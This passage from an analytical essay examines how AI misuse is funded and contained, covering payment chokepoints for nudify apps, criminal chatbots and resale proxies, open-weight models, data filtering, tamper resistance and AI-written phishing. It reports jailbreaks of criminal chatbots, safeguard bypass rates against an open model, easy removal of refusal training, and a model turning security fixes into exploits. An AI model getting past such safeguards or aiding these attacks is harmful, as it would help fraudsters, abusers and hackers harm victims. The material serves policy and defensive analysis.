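These checks turned away real buyers too. After one programme demanded photo ID, an affiliate reported that only about 10 per cent of orders were going through. Somebody buying pills from a stranger has good reason not to send a copy of a passport, but honest developers accept identity checks on model APIs because they need the service.

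Merchants also lied about what they sold. In 2010 nearly 90 per cent of pharmacy payments had the right category code. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes, merchants began describing pills as cosmetics or groceries, and by the last two months of the study about 70 per cent of payments were miscoded. One programme selling software took payments through the merchant account of a Spanish car rental agency. Miscoding undermines the proposal that issuing banks refuse whole categories of payment. But it also gives anyone a simpler complaint to make against a merchant, because it breaks the card networks' rules whatever the product.

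Specialist companies later took over hiding the merchants. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes companies that handled payments for counterfeiters, screened out test purchases, and shared blacklists of suspected testers. Merchants still had to pay these companies for card processing, which an ordinary shop gets cheaply from its bank.

### When sellers give up on cards

Pharmacies that lost their card processing tried PayPal, Western Union, cash on delivery and Bitcoin. According to Savage, their sales fell by an order of magnitude because American customers wouldn't use unfamiliar ways to pay. He said the exceptions were buyers of drugs such as oxycodone, who want the product badly enough to pay that way, and ransomware victims, who are frightened enough to do so.

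Fake antivirus software shows what such an exception can lead to. From 2008 to 2010, sellers of these programs took in about $130 million by frightening people into paying $60 to $80 by card to remove imaginary viruses. Thomas, Huang and colleagues report that the trade ended abruptly in 2011, after police, banks and researchers froze its payments and broke up a botnet that had distributed the programs. Ransomware then took its place. It did more damage to each victim, because it really did lock up their files, and it had much less need of banks, because it demanded $100 to $400 in Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers, which no bank could refund.

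Spam survived too. Writing in 2015, Thomas, Huang and colleagues still described it as a thriving source of criminal profit.

### Who gets paid when AI is misused

Thomas, Huang and colleagues divide online crime into *profit centres*, which bring in money from the public, and *support centres*, which sell tools and services to other criminals. A pill shop is a profit centre, while a botnet for rent and a seller of fake Twitter accounts are support centres. Support centres depend on the money that profit centres bring in, so cutting off a profit centre's payments eventually hurts its suppliers as well. The distinction also helps to predict how customers will pay, because members of the public want to use a card, while criminals are used to digital currencies.

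| Business | Type | Who pays | How they usually pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps that make fake nude images | Profit centre | Members of the public | Card, cryptocurrency, or Telegram's in-app currency |
| Resale proxies in China | Mostly a profit centre | Programmers and companies; sometimes firms copying a model | Alipay or WeChat Pay |
| Criminal chatbots | Support centre | Fraudsters and hackers, or people who hope to be | Cryptocurrency |

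Other AI-assisted businesses also have customers. AkiraBot, for example, advertised a $30 service, and anyone could have bought it and looked up which merchant account received the money. Losing that account might have hurt its operators more than losing an API key.

### Criminal chatbots

In 2023, sellers on underground forums began to advertise chatbots that would write malicious code and phishing emails. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found 14 such services, most costing between $65 and $199 a month. Several were ordinary models sold under new names. BadGPT and XXXGPT, for instance, both ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and XXXGPT used a jailbreak to get past the model's safeguards.

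WormGPT, the best-known service, got a great deal of publicity but was a small business. It took payment in Bitcoin and Ethereum, whose transactions are public, so Lin and colleagues could add up what two of its addresses received. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, they took in 84 payments worth a total of $28,325. The imaginary pharmacy programme above would take in more than that in a day. WormGPT may have had other addresses, and the market has had three years to grow since then.

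Card companies could do nothing about these sales. But buyers who pay in cryptocurrency can't get a refund from a bank, and sellers took advantage of this. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received access to any of them. Other customers had the same experience. A market where sellers can keep the money without delivering anything is likely to stay small if many of them cheat.

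By March 2024, only four of the nine services that the researchers had obtained still worked. Two had lost their websites, and the other three had stopped because OpenAI retired the old models they ran on. OpenAI did this to simplify its product range rather than to fight crime, but it still closed more of these services than anyone who tried to cut off their payments. The chokepoint for chatbot sellers who depend on someone else's model is the supply of models, at least as long as the model has an owner who can withdraw it.

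### Apps that undress people

"Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone, usually a woman, into a fake nude image. Like the pill shops, they sell to the public, want to accept card payments, and pay commission to affiliates who bring in customers. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes one service that claims its affiliates have earned $2.6 million, though Graphika could not verify this. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) counted 1,543 people who mentioned at least one of these apps on six Reddit forums about sexual AI images. These people were also likely to share referral codes.

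The main difference from pills is that nudify apps harm someone other than the buyer. A pill buyer risks only their own health and money, but the person in a fake nude image isn't a party to the sale and may not know about it. A dissatisfied customer might report a pharmacy to their bank, but a satisfied customer of a nudify app won't report the seller.

ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 websites that together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Images cost as little as $1. Total revenue is harder to establish, but *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites the publication Indicator's estimate of more than $36 million. That would make the whole trade about the size of one large pharmacy programme.

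Several companies have tried to cut these sellers off. PayPal banned Clothoff, one of the best-known apps. Investigators consulted by CBS News found that Clothoff and similar sites then sent customers' payments through sham websites that pretended to sell flowers or photography lessons. PayPal closed the sham shops' accounts when it found them, and Clothoff opened new ones. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported that Clothoff's main site had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than double its monthly average for the previous winter and spring. Visits don't measure sales, but there is no sign that the ban hurt Clothoff's business.

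The difficulty of replacing a lost account may explain this. A pharmacy programme that lost its acquiring bank also lost a large reserve and needed weeks of work to replace the bank. An account with an online payment company takes far less time to open and may hold little money when it closes, so Clothoff's loss was closer in difficulty to replacing a domain name than to replacing an acquiring bank.

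In 2025, 47 American state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay, asking them to look for sellers of these tools and to stop serving any they knew of. In March 2026, ISD's survey still found signs of Stripe, Square or PayPal on dozens of the 181 sites. The survey did not test whether those payments worked, and it found no evidence that the companies knew about them.

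ISD examined 28 of the sites more closely. Some had a "pay by card" button that showed a familiar Visa screen but led to a cryptocurrency seller, which then paid the site. One site with more than a million visitors a month recruited people to accept payments through their own Venmo or Cash App accounts and pass the money on, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. At least four sites accepted Stars, the in-app currency of the messaging service Telegram, and many nudify bots inside Telegram accept only Stars.

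These arrangements suggest that the operators share the pill shops' weakness of depending on customers who want to pay in the usual way. They wouldn't disguise a cryptocurrency purchase as a card payment unless they expected to lose customers who saw what it really was.

Disguised payments still depend on large Western companies. Customers can buy Telegram Stars through the app stores of Apple and Google, both of which prohibit nudify apps. Both stores have shown that they can act against these apps. In March 2026 ISD easily found nudify apps in both, but by June the same searches no longer found them. Stopping Telegram's nudify bots from cashing in Stars would be harder, because the stores see only the purchase of Stars and not what the customer later spends them on. Telegram does see this, so Apple and Google would have to make Telegram responsible for blocking these bots' payouts.

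Nobody has yet made test purchases from every nudify app and then from every replacement, as Microsoft did with software pirates. This would be cheap, and an investigator can buy credits without making an image of anyone. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that several nudify sites had almost identical payment pages and overlapping company names, so there may be fewer businesses to pursue than websites. A nudify app that processes card payments as a flower shop is also miscoding its sales, and banks act on miscoding without asking who owns a trademark.

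The campaign has no one to pay for it. Microsoft had lawyers, a budget and lost sales to recover, but a teenager who appears in a fake picture shared by classmates has none of these. An attorney general's office or a publicly funded charity could run the campaign, provided it kept working on it after sending the first letter.

### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai is a large American website where people share image-making models and pictures. Much of what it hosts is lawful, but it also hosted many small add-ons that teach a model to reproduce a real person's face and body. Across all such websites, researchers have counted almost 35,000 of these add-ons, most of them sexual.

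In May 2025 Civitai's card processor dropped the site because it was uncomfortable with sexually explicit AI images. Civitai stayed open and turned to cryptocurrency and other payment methods. That month it also banned all models and images that depict real people, and told users that the specialist payment companies it was talking to required this.

This was a better result than PayPal got from Clothoff, which had no respectable business to save. A business that wants to remain respectable will change its rules to get its card payments back. But the ban did not affect copies that people had already downloaded, which other websites could host again.

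### Resale proxies and Chinese payment apps

Customers of the Chinese resale proxies usually pay through Alipay or WeChat Pay. These are also chokepoints, since two companies handle most mobile payments in China. But both companies answer to the Chinese government, which rejects American complaints about model copying. If OpenAI or Anthropic made test purchases from the proxies, they would have nobody to send the results to.

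However, the proxies also make payments that do pass through Western companies. They have to use cards from supported countries to pay for the accounts they resell, and the model provider, as the merchant, can decide which cards to accept. The pharmacies kept out test buyers by refusing cards from particular issuers. A model provider could do the same if it found that one seller of prepaid or virtual cards supplied the cards used for a large share of its fraudulent accounts. Some honest customers use such cards too, so it would be fairer to ask for one more proof of identity than to turn them away.

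This would raise the cost of accounts that proxies pay for. It would not affect accounts that run on free credits, or stolen keys, whose use is billed to the victim's card.

### Misuse that earns no money

Cutting off payments can stop only people who are trying to make money. The French-speaking activist who broke into political parties' systems sold nothing, and most people trying to make a biological weapon wouldn't be selling anything either. A man who uses a free tool to make a fake nude image of his former girlfriend has no customers to lose, although the tool's owner may have some.

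Government-backed users are also out of reach, because they spend a budget instead of earning an income. Thomas, Huang and colleagues give a Russian example from before the age of AI, in which someone who wasn't relying on sales paid for more than 25,000 fake Twitter accounts to drown out talk of fraud in a parliamentary election. Defenders might still go after the support centres that sell accounts to governments, if those suppliers have Western customers or banks. A company that copies a model for its own use doesn't even need to pay its suppliers in dollars, and it earns its money later by selling its own product, often legally.

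Hackers who demand ransoms have asked for cryptocurrency since long before they used AI. To spend it, they usually have to change it into ordinary money at an exchange, and governments can regulate exchanges. Regulating exchanges is slower than complaining to Visa, and it works the same way whether or not the hacker uses an AI model.

### Payment companies as censors

The same power can silence people who have broken no law. In 2010 the website WikiLeaks published secret American military and diplomatic documents. Within months Moneybookers, PayPal, Visa and Mastercard had stopped handling donations to it. *Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy, 2015) points out that no court had ordered this or found WikiLeaks guilty of anything. Documents that came out later showed that congressional staff had pressured Visa and Mastercard. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, said the blockade cost it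 95 per cent of its revenue.

Bridy makes a related criticism of the campaign against counterfeiters. Copyright and trademark owners had tried to make card companies responsible for policing infringement, but failed in court and in Congress. In 2011, the White House persuaded the card companies to sign a voluntary agreement to do much of this policing, though no law required it. The agreement lets private companies decide whether a merchant has broken the law, even in countries where American law doesn't apply. A court would have to hear from the merchant before ruling and explain its decision.

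Defenders of the practice can answer that card companies have never had to serve everyone. Their contracts already forbid sales that are illegal in the buyer's country, and merchants accept this when they sign up. A test purchase is also good evidence, because it shows what the merchant sold and which account took the money, and the merchant's bank may dispute it. Nobody had such evidence against WikiLeaks. Waiting for the courts can also leave the people pictured by nudify apps without help, because the apps' operators are often anonymous and abroad, and victims can't sue someone they can't find.

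This answer is convincing for a business that sells only an illegal product. The bank's right to dispute a complaint protects merchants less than it seems to, since few banks would risk a fine for one small customer, but nudify apps are rarely accused wrongly. Britain now bans both making and sharing sexual images of people without their consent, so a card company that refuses to serve such an app there is applying a rule that Parliament made.

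The answer is much weaker for a website with many lawful users. Civitai's processor objected to explicit AI images in general, including drawings of imaginary adults as well as fakes of real women. No legislature had banned the drawings, and the artists who made them had nobody to appeal to. Card companies could avoid much of this by telling a merchant which sales are illegal, showing the evidence, and allowing time to stop those sales before closing the account. A demand that Civitai remove only images of real people would have dealt with the abuse without affecting the drawings.

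## Open-weight models: misuse without a provider

Civitai's ban could not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and a ban on any open-weight model has the same limit. Anyone who downloads such a model becomes its operator, and most of the defences described so far work only if the operator chooses to use them.

Many people use open models through a *host*, a company that runs the models on its own computers and charges by the token. A host can do almost everything a provider can to prevent misuse.

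| Defence | Closed model | Open model at a host | Open model on the abuser's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The provider decides | The host decides | None |
| Account records | Cover the provider's customers | Cover that host's customers | None |
| Rate limits and prices | The provider sets both | The host sets both, in competition with other hosts | Only the cost of hardware and electricity |
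| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them | The host may run them | The abuser can leave them out |
| Suspension | Ends access to the provider's models | Ends access at that host | Impossible |
| Cutting off the abuser's income | Possible if the abuser sells something | The same | The same |

A model's training to refuse harmful requests is one safeguard that remains when its weights are released. However, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls such training "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights. Open-weight models also often have little of this training to begin with. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or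 sensitive biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI.

Z.ai added more protection to the next version, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past it 64 to 100 per cent of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. However, AISI, which does not compete with Z.ai, also found that safeguards barely hindered it when it tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model.

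### Anyone could run a mail server

Email has always had the problem that open-weight models pose, because anyone could set up a mail server and nobody could revoke it. Defenders therefore worked on the recipient's mail server, the networks in between and the banks, which a spammer couldn't own. They didn't need to control the software that composed the message.

All three remain when abusers run the model themselves. A phisher who generates emails on their own computer still has to deliver them. Replacing blocked domain names already costs far more than generating the text, so a free model saves the phisher only the smaller expense.

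In one respect, though, a private model is harder to contain than a private mail server. A mail server is useless unless other servers accept its mail, so Gmail and Outlook could set conditions for accepting it. The owner of a private model can use it without anyone else's acceptance, and the model has no network address to put on a blocklist or domain that could build up a reputation.

The lack of a provider matters more for some kinds of misuse than for others. Spam, scams and break-ins eventually reach someone else's computer, where they can be looked for. Someone who asks a model they run privately about a pathogen sends nothing to anyone, so the first outward sign may be an order for laboratory supplies. Theft of access mostly disappears, since nobody needs a stolen key or thousands of false accounts to get a model that is free to download.

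### Hosts, download sites and hardware

Companies that host open-weight models for a fee are the strongest remaining point of control. The largest open models are hard to run, and much of their use goes through these hosts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August, eight of the ten most heavily used models on the routing service OpenRouter were open-weight. A host can see the requests and which card paid for them, so it can apply every defence a provider has.

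A company that hosts an open-weight model has less reason to police misuse than a provider that developed its own. The developer has a reputation to protect, and nobody else can sell its model without its agreement. A host competes, mostly on price, with a dozen others selling the same model. In AISI's tests, a run of 100 million tokens against a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro at its developer's prices. At $30 an hour, the whole $1.19 would pay for a little over two minutes of a human reviewer's time. DeepSeek raised its output prices in August, by up to 4.6 times according to Mozilla, but even with the largest increase, the run would pay for only about eleven minutes.

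An abuser also needs only one careless host, as a spammer once needed only one open relay. Pressure worked on relay owners, and it might work on hosts if it came from the cloud companies that rent them chips or the banks that handle their card payments. Nobody seems to have tried this in an organised way. Customers who rent chips directly and install the model themselves are even harder to police, because the cloud company knows who is paying and for how many hours but sees none of their requests.

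Download sites are a weaker control. They can require registration and remove models altered for harmful purposes. These steps are worthwhile because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, a single modification can give many users a model with weakened safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that people have already altered many open models to perform harmful tasks or to switch off safeguards.

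Removing an altered model from a website is like taking a domain name from a spammer, who can get another within minutes. The person who altered the model still has it and can upload it elsewhere. Removal mainly stops casual users, who would have taken whatever their first search turned up. That could prevent a lot of harm from fake nude images, where many users are teenagers with no technical skill, but it would not prevent much hacking.

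Some people can't afford the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times what an ordinary laptop has. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore predicts that misuse of the very largest models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups.

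An open model doesn't have to be the largest to be the best at hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts Z.ai's model at 320 billion parameters, about a ninth the size of Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3 was the best open model for hacking in October. At half a byte each, its parameters take up 160 gigabytes, which easily fits on a single server. Mozilla puts the best model that runs on one server ten points below the top of a widely used index of AI ability, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip 23 points below. But an August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip match the leading models within a year or less.

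### What developers can leave out

A developer's last chance to act is before release. It can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data, or train the finished model to make its safeguards hard to undo, which researchers call *tamper resistance*. Researchers measure both by training the model further on the forbidden subject and counting the steps, or small adjustments to its parameters, before the ability returns.

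Filtering training data has had better results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a dataset and trained small models from scratch on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. An attacker would first have to find that much text, the equivalent of more than 2,000 books. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as over ten times the resistance achieved by methods applied after training. Further training on unrelated text, which can accidentally damage other safeguards, did not weaken this one.

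The experiment has limits. One type of attack did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version of the test. The models were also very small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so connecting a filtered model to a search engine would restore its access to whatever filtered information the search engine can find.

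Tamper resistance added after training has a worse record. Developers often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open models against nine types of attack to compare them on equal terms, reports that the best methods have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

Developers rarely run such tests before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only leading open model whose developer is known to have reported them.

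In October 2026 Moonshot tried filtering the training data of a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published the result. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Moonshot had noticed that its ability to break into software rose steadily during the extra training, though nobody was trying to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company removed security-related material from two later stages of training, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with one trained on all the data.

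The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. The unfiltered version succeeded in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the filtered version in 81.0 per cent.

Filtering thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But if the failures are independent, an attacker with two flaws to choose from will still get at least one to work 96 per cent of the time. Maier calls the result more modest than Moonshot suggests, and notes that the filtered model is still substantially better at this task than Kimi K3 was.

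Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, although the two experiments don't show this directly because they measured different things. Facts about a particular virus appear in a limited number of documents, which a developer can leave out of the training data without much loss. Breaking into a program takes much the same understanding as repairing it, and no developer will leave out programming.

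### How far behind open models are

If filtering can't make an open model safe, it matters how soon open models can do what the best closed ones do today. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

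The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. The "three months" figure is therefore the lag at one point between such releases. Tests that developers can study in advance may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

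The research group Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to compare GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. AISI ran its own tests, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds results from three newer, better-defended networks.

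| Source | Comparison | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
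| AISI | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro against a closed model from June | About 5 months |

AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed models in hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI now thinks it has stayed roughly the same since July. In AISI's latest result, Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled a model that had been one of the strongest closed models five months earlier, even though Moonshot had filtered out security material.

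### What a few months can buy

A provider's controls can't permanently keep an ability from attackers if an open model will have it in half a year, but they can give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, only to selected defenders, under the name Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has comparable abilities, in August.

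Whether the four months protected anyone depends on what happened to those weaknesses afterwards. A head start closes a hole only if

time to find it + time to fix it + time to install the fix < length of the head start

AI has shortened the first term enormously and helps with the second, but the third has hardly changed. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Lohn (2026) calls getting fixes into real systems "the hard part". Cautious owners delay installing fixes because some machines can't easily be restarted and fixes sometimes crash the computers they are meant to protect.

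Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the vulnerability was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model turned a fix into an attack that could read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords as soon as a web page loaded. It did this for six recent versions of the browser. A defender who uses the head start to find 10,000 vulnerabilities and then publishes the fixes slowly may therefore help attackers find them. Lohn had warned of this in April.

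The head start helps most with software whose maker can repair it quietly and update every copy within days. It helps much less with equipment that is slow to update, such as an old hospital scanner.

Providers could also use these measurements to decide how strict their filters should be. When only a closed model can do something dangerous, it may be worth blocking many harmless requests to stop the harmful ones. Once a downloadable model can do the same thing, many abusers can switch to it, so a provider that never relaxes its filter will end up inconveniencing mostly honest people.

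### Paying for what is free

People still steal access to closed models and resell it at a discount, and buyers pay significant amounts for it. They would probably have little reason to do so if open models were equally useful for abuse.

Part of the answer is that many buyers are ordinary programmers, whose demand is evidence about quality but very little evidence about crime. Convenience also matters, since a stolen key works at once and needs no server.

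But attackers have shown the same preference. Lohn describes a Chinese hacker who ran a series of real attacks by combining about twenty AI models in different roles. The hacker used Anthropic's models, although Chinese ones were free. This is decent evidence that a six-month lead matters to criminals, and that monitoring closed models catches people who could in principle have used open ones.

This is weaker evidence about what such people would do if the closed models became unavailable. According to Lohn, the attacks were not sophisticated. The hacker used familiar tools, and AI helped because it could keep trying. Anthropic disclosed the case in November 2025. By the following summer, AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far into AISI's simulated network as the best Claude model from November 2025. A hacker could now carry out the same plan with a downloaded model.

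Attackers already use open models, most clearly to make sexual images. The tens of thousands of add-ons that reproduce real people's faces and bodies work only because anyone can modify the underlying image model. Lin and colleagues also found that some of the criminal chatbots on sale in 2023 were "uncensored" open models. For hacking, the public evidence consists mostly of experiments and warnings. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports researchers' worry that GLM-5.2 makes advanced hacking cheaper, but it does not count actual break-ins.

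The shortage of published cases involving open-weight models is hard to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI can report misuse because they can read the requests sent to their models. No provider can read the requests when a hacker runs a model on their own server, and the victim's logs may not show whether a model ran the attack, or which one. Published cases will therefore always make it look as if criminals prefer closed models, whether or not they do.

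### The argument over release

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to decide whether an open model is too dangerous in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask about *marginal risk*, meaning the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and older tools. Their test has six steps:

1. Say exactly who would do what with the model.
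2. Estimate the risk that exists without it.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Their phishing example depends mainly on the third step. A phishing email does no harm until somebody follows the link or opens the file, and mail filters, browsers and operating systems guard against that no matter who or what wrote the text. On this view, an open model that writes fluent phishing emails adds little risk. The history of spam supports this view, because spammers were never short of text.

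When they applied the test to published research on other dangers, including hacking and biological weapons, they found too little evidence to say how much open models added to the risk. That was fair in 2024. For hacking, the fourth step can now be answered, because a downloadable model turns a published software fix into a working attack for $1,000.

Developers of open models make a version of this argument. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aims to keep its open weights from pushing hacking ability beyond what the best existing models can do. The company points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been on sale for at least three months.

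A marginal-risk test should compare a new open model with what attackers can already use, rather than with the full capabilities of closed models. Attackers can already use the open models in circulation and whatever they can get out of closed models despite classifiers, account records and the threat of suspension. An open model that trails the best closed models by three months can therefore still be more useful to an attacker than anything available before it. If each new model passes as long as it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one released, repeated tests will also miss the total increase in risk.

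The main argument for keeping some models closed is that release is permanent. AISI describes the risk from open release of a dangerous model as "persistent and irreversible". Suppose a model causes $1 million of harm a month, its developer notices after two months, and the world needs three years to adapt its defences. The developer can withdraw a closed model at that point, after $2 million of harm, but an open model keeps causing harm for the full three years, for a total of $36 million. These figures are invented, but the ratio explains why somebody might accept a doubtful model behind an API and still refuse to publish its weights. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned publicly about open models with hacking skills close to the best available. OpenAI has a commercial interest here because it sells closed models, but that is no reason to think the warning is wrong.

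Open-weight models also have real benefits, many of them for defenders. A company can run an open model on its own servers without sending its source code or customer records to anyone else. Lohn says that even major American companies use Chinese models for this reason. AISI adds that nobody can alter or retire a model after a customer has built something on it, and that some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

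Open models also help people excluded by closed providers' vetting. Baptista and Chen reported that when GLM-5.3 came out, Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too, not only the organisations a few companies choose. A malware analyst whose work keeps triggering a provider's classifiers has reason to agree. Moonshot makes a similar argument about old software that seldom gets a security review.

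Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models have caught up enough in hacking that nobody can reserve these abilities for well-meaning people. That seems right for the abilities open models have now, but not for those they will have next year, which developers can still delay.

Some developers already delay releasing weights for a short time. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model, and Moonshot published its weights eleven days after opening its API. Two weeks is enough to find an embarrassing fault in a model, but much too short to fix the software that the model can break into. A developer that ran a model behind its own monitored API for three or four months would learn what people try to do with it before irreversibly releasing the weights, but would also lose customers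 to any rival that didn't wait.

The case for keeping models closed depends on the type of misuse. For spam and phishing, the marginal-risk argument is convincing, and doing so would achieve little. The case is stronger for sexual images of real people, because no filter checks a picture before classmates receive it, though developers decided years ago to release the existing open image models. The evidence that models add to the risk from pathogens is weak, but so are the defences that would remain after release. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can leave the most dangerous material out of the training data without making the model much less useful to everyone else. Releasing an open model trained this way seems better than either a ban or an unfiltered release.

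Governments, rather than developers, may decide whether models are released with open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would have missed most of the popular ones, since seven of the eight open models among OpenRouter's ten most used were Chinese. China's draft export controls, published in October, would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find weaknesses in software. A general programming model like Kimi K3.1 Pro can help with both, and how Beijing classifies such models could affect the supply of open weights more than any US rule.

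## Defences where the harm arrives

Nobody can recall a model from an abuser's own computer, but most of its output still has to reach somebody. The same was true of spam, and the companies that handled incoming email became its main opponents.

Mailbox providers had good reasons to fight spam. They paid to carry it, store it and answer complaints about it, and users who got too much of it could move to a competitor. A large provider also saw mail from every sender to millions of people, so it could see thousands of near-copies of a message when each recipient saw only one odd email. It could then put those messages in the junk folder without permission from the spammer, the spammer's network or the maker of the spammer's software.

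Most AI misuse also has someone at the receiving end, though seldom someone with all of these advantages.

### AI-written mail at the filter

Language models may now write more than half of all spam. For Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the email security company and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago analysed unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They trained software to recognise AI-written text. To gauge its reliability, they assumed that people had written every email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and counted any of these that it flagged as false alarms. By April 2025 the software flagged 51 per cent of spam as AI-written, but only 14 per cent of *business email compromise*, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a bank transfer.

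Attackers seemed to use the models to correct their English and to try out different wordings of one message. AI-written emails conveyed about as much urgency as the others, so the tactics had hardly changed. Barracuda thinks the better language probably helps messages get past filters. The study couldn't measure this because it included only emails that Barracuda's filters had caught. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, sees no cause for worry as long as AI-written spam is only text.

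Direct tests of filters are less reassuring. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) found that Gmail's filter, Proofpoint and the open-source program SpamAssassin all detected phishing emails less often after a language model had rephrased them. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, a Teesside University study, tested 63 emails written by GPT-4o on Yahoo, Gmail and Outlook. Yahoo blocked 90 per cent, while Gmail let through 86 per cent and Outlook 96 per cent. Without human-written emails for comparison, these figures can't show that the AI wording caused the failures, but they do show that results vary widely between filters.

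An email filter can judge a message by more than its wording. In August 2025 Microsoft caught a phishing campaign that had probably used AI to disguise malicious code. Microsoft's *AI vs AI detecting an AI obfuscated phishing campaign* (2025) credits signals from the sending infrastructure, the sender's behaviour and the context of the message, which an attacker's use of AI leaves largely unchanged. Proofpoint, however, finds that AI is removing behavioural signs too, and recommends judging messages by their purpose, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). Both companies sell the kind of filter they recommend. Still, a phisher needs a working link or account however the message is worded, and those are as easy to block as they were before attackers used AI.

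Filters also have to make up for phishing emails that get more clicks once delivered. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared phishing emails on 7,700 people during a university's security training. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9 per cent of recipients. Emails that a model had personalised from web searches got 10.0 per cent, at about three cents each, and emails personalised by hand got 24.2 per cent. The AI's advantage over generic emails is smaller than the one Heiding and colleagues measured on 101 people, but the larger sample makes it more trustworthy. If AI-personalised emails replaced generic ones at these click rates, a filter that used to stop 99 per cent of phishing would have to stop 99.6 per cent to keep clicks the same. The team ran open models on its own machines, so no provider could have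 refused the work.

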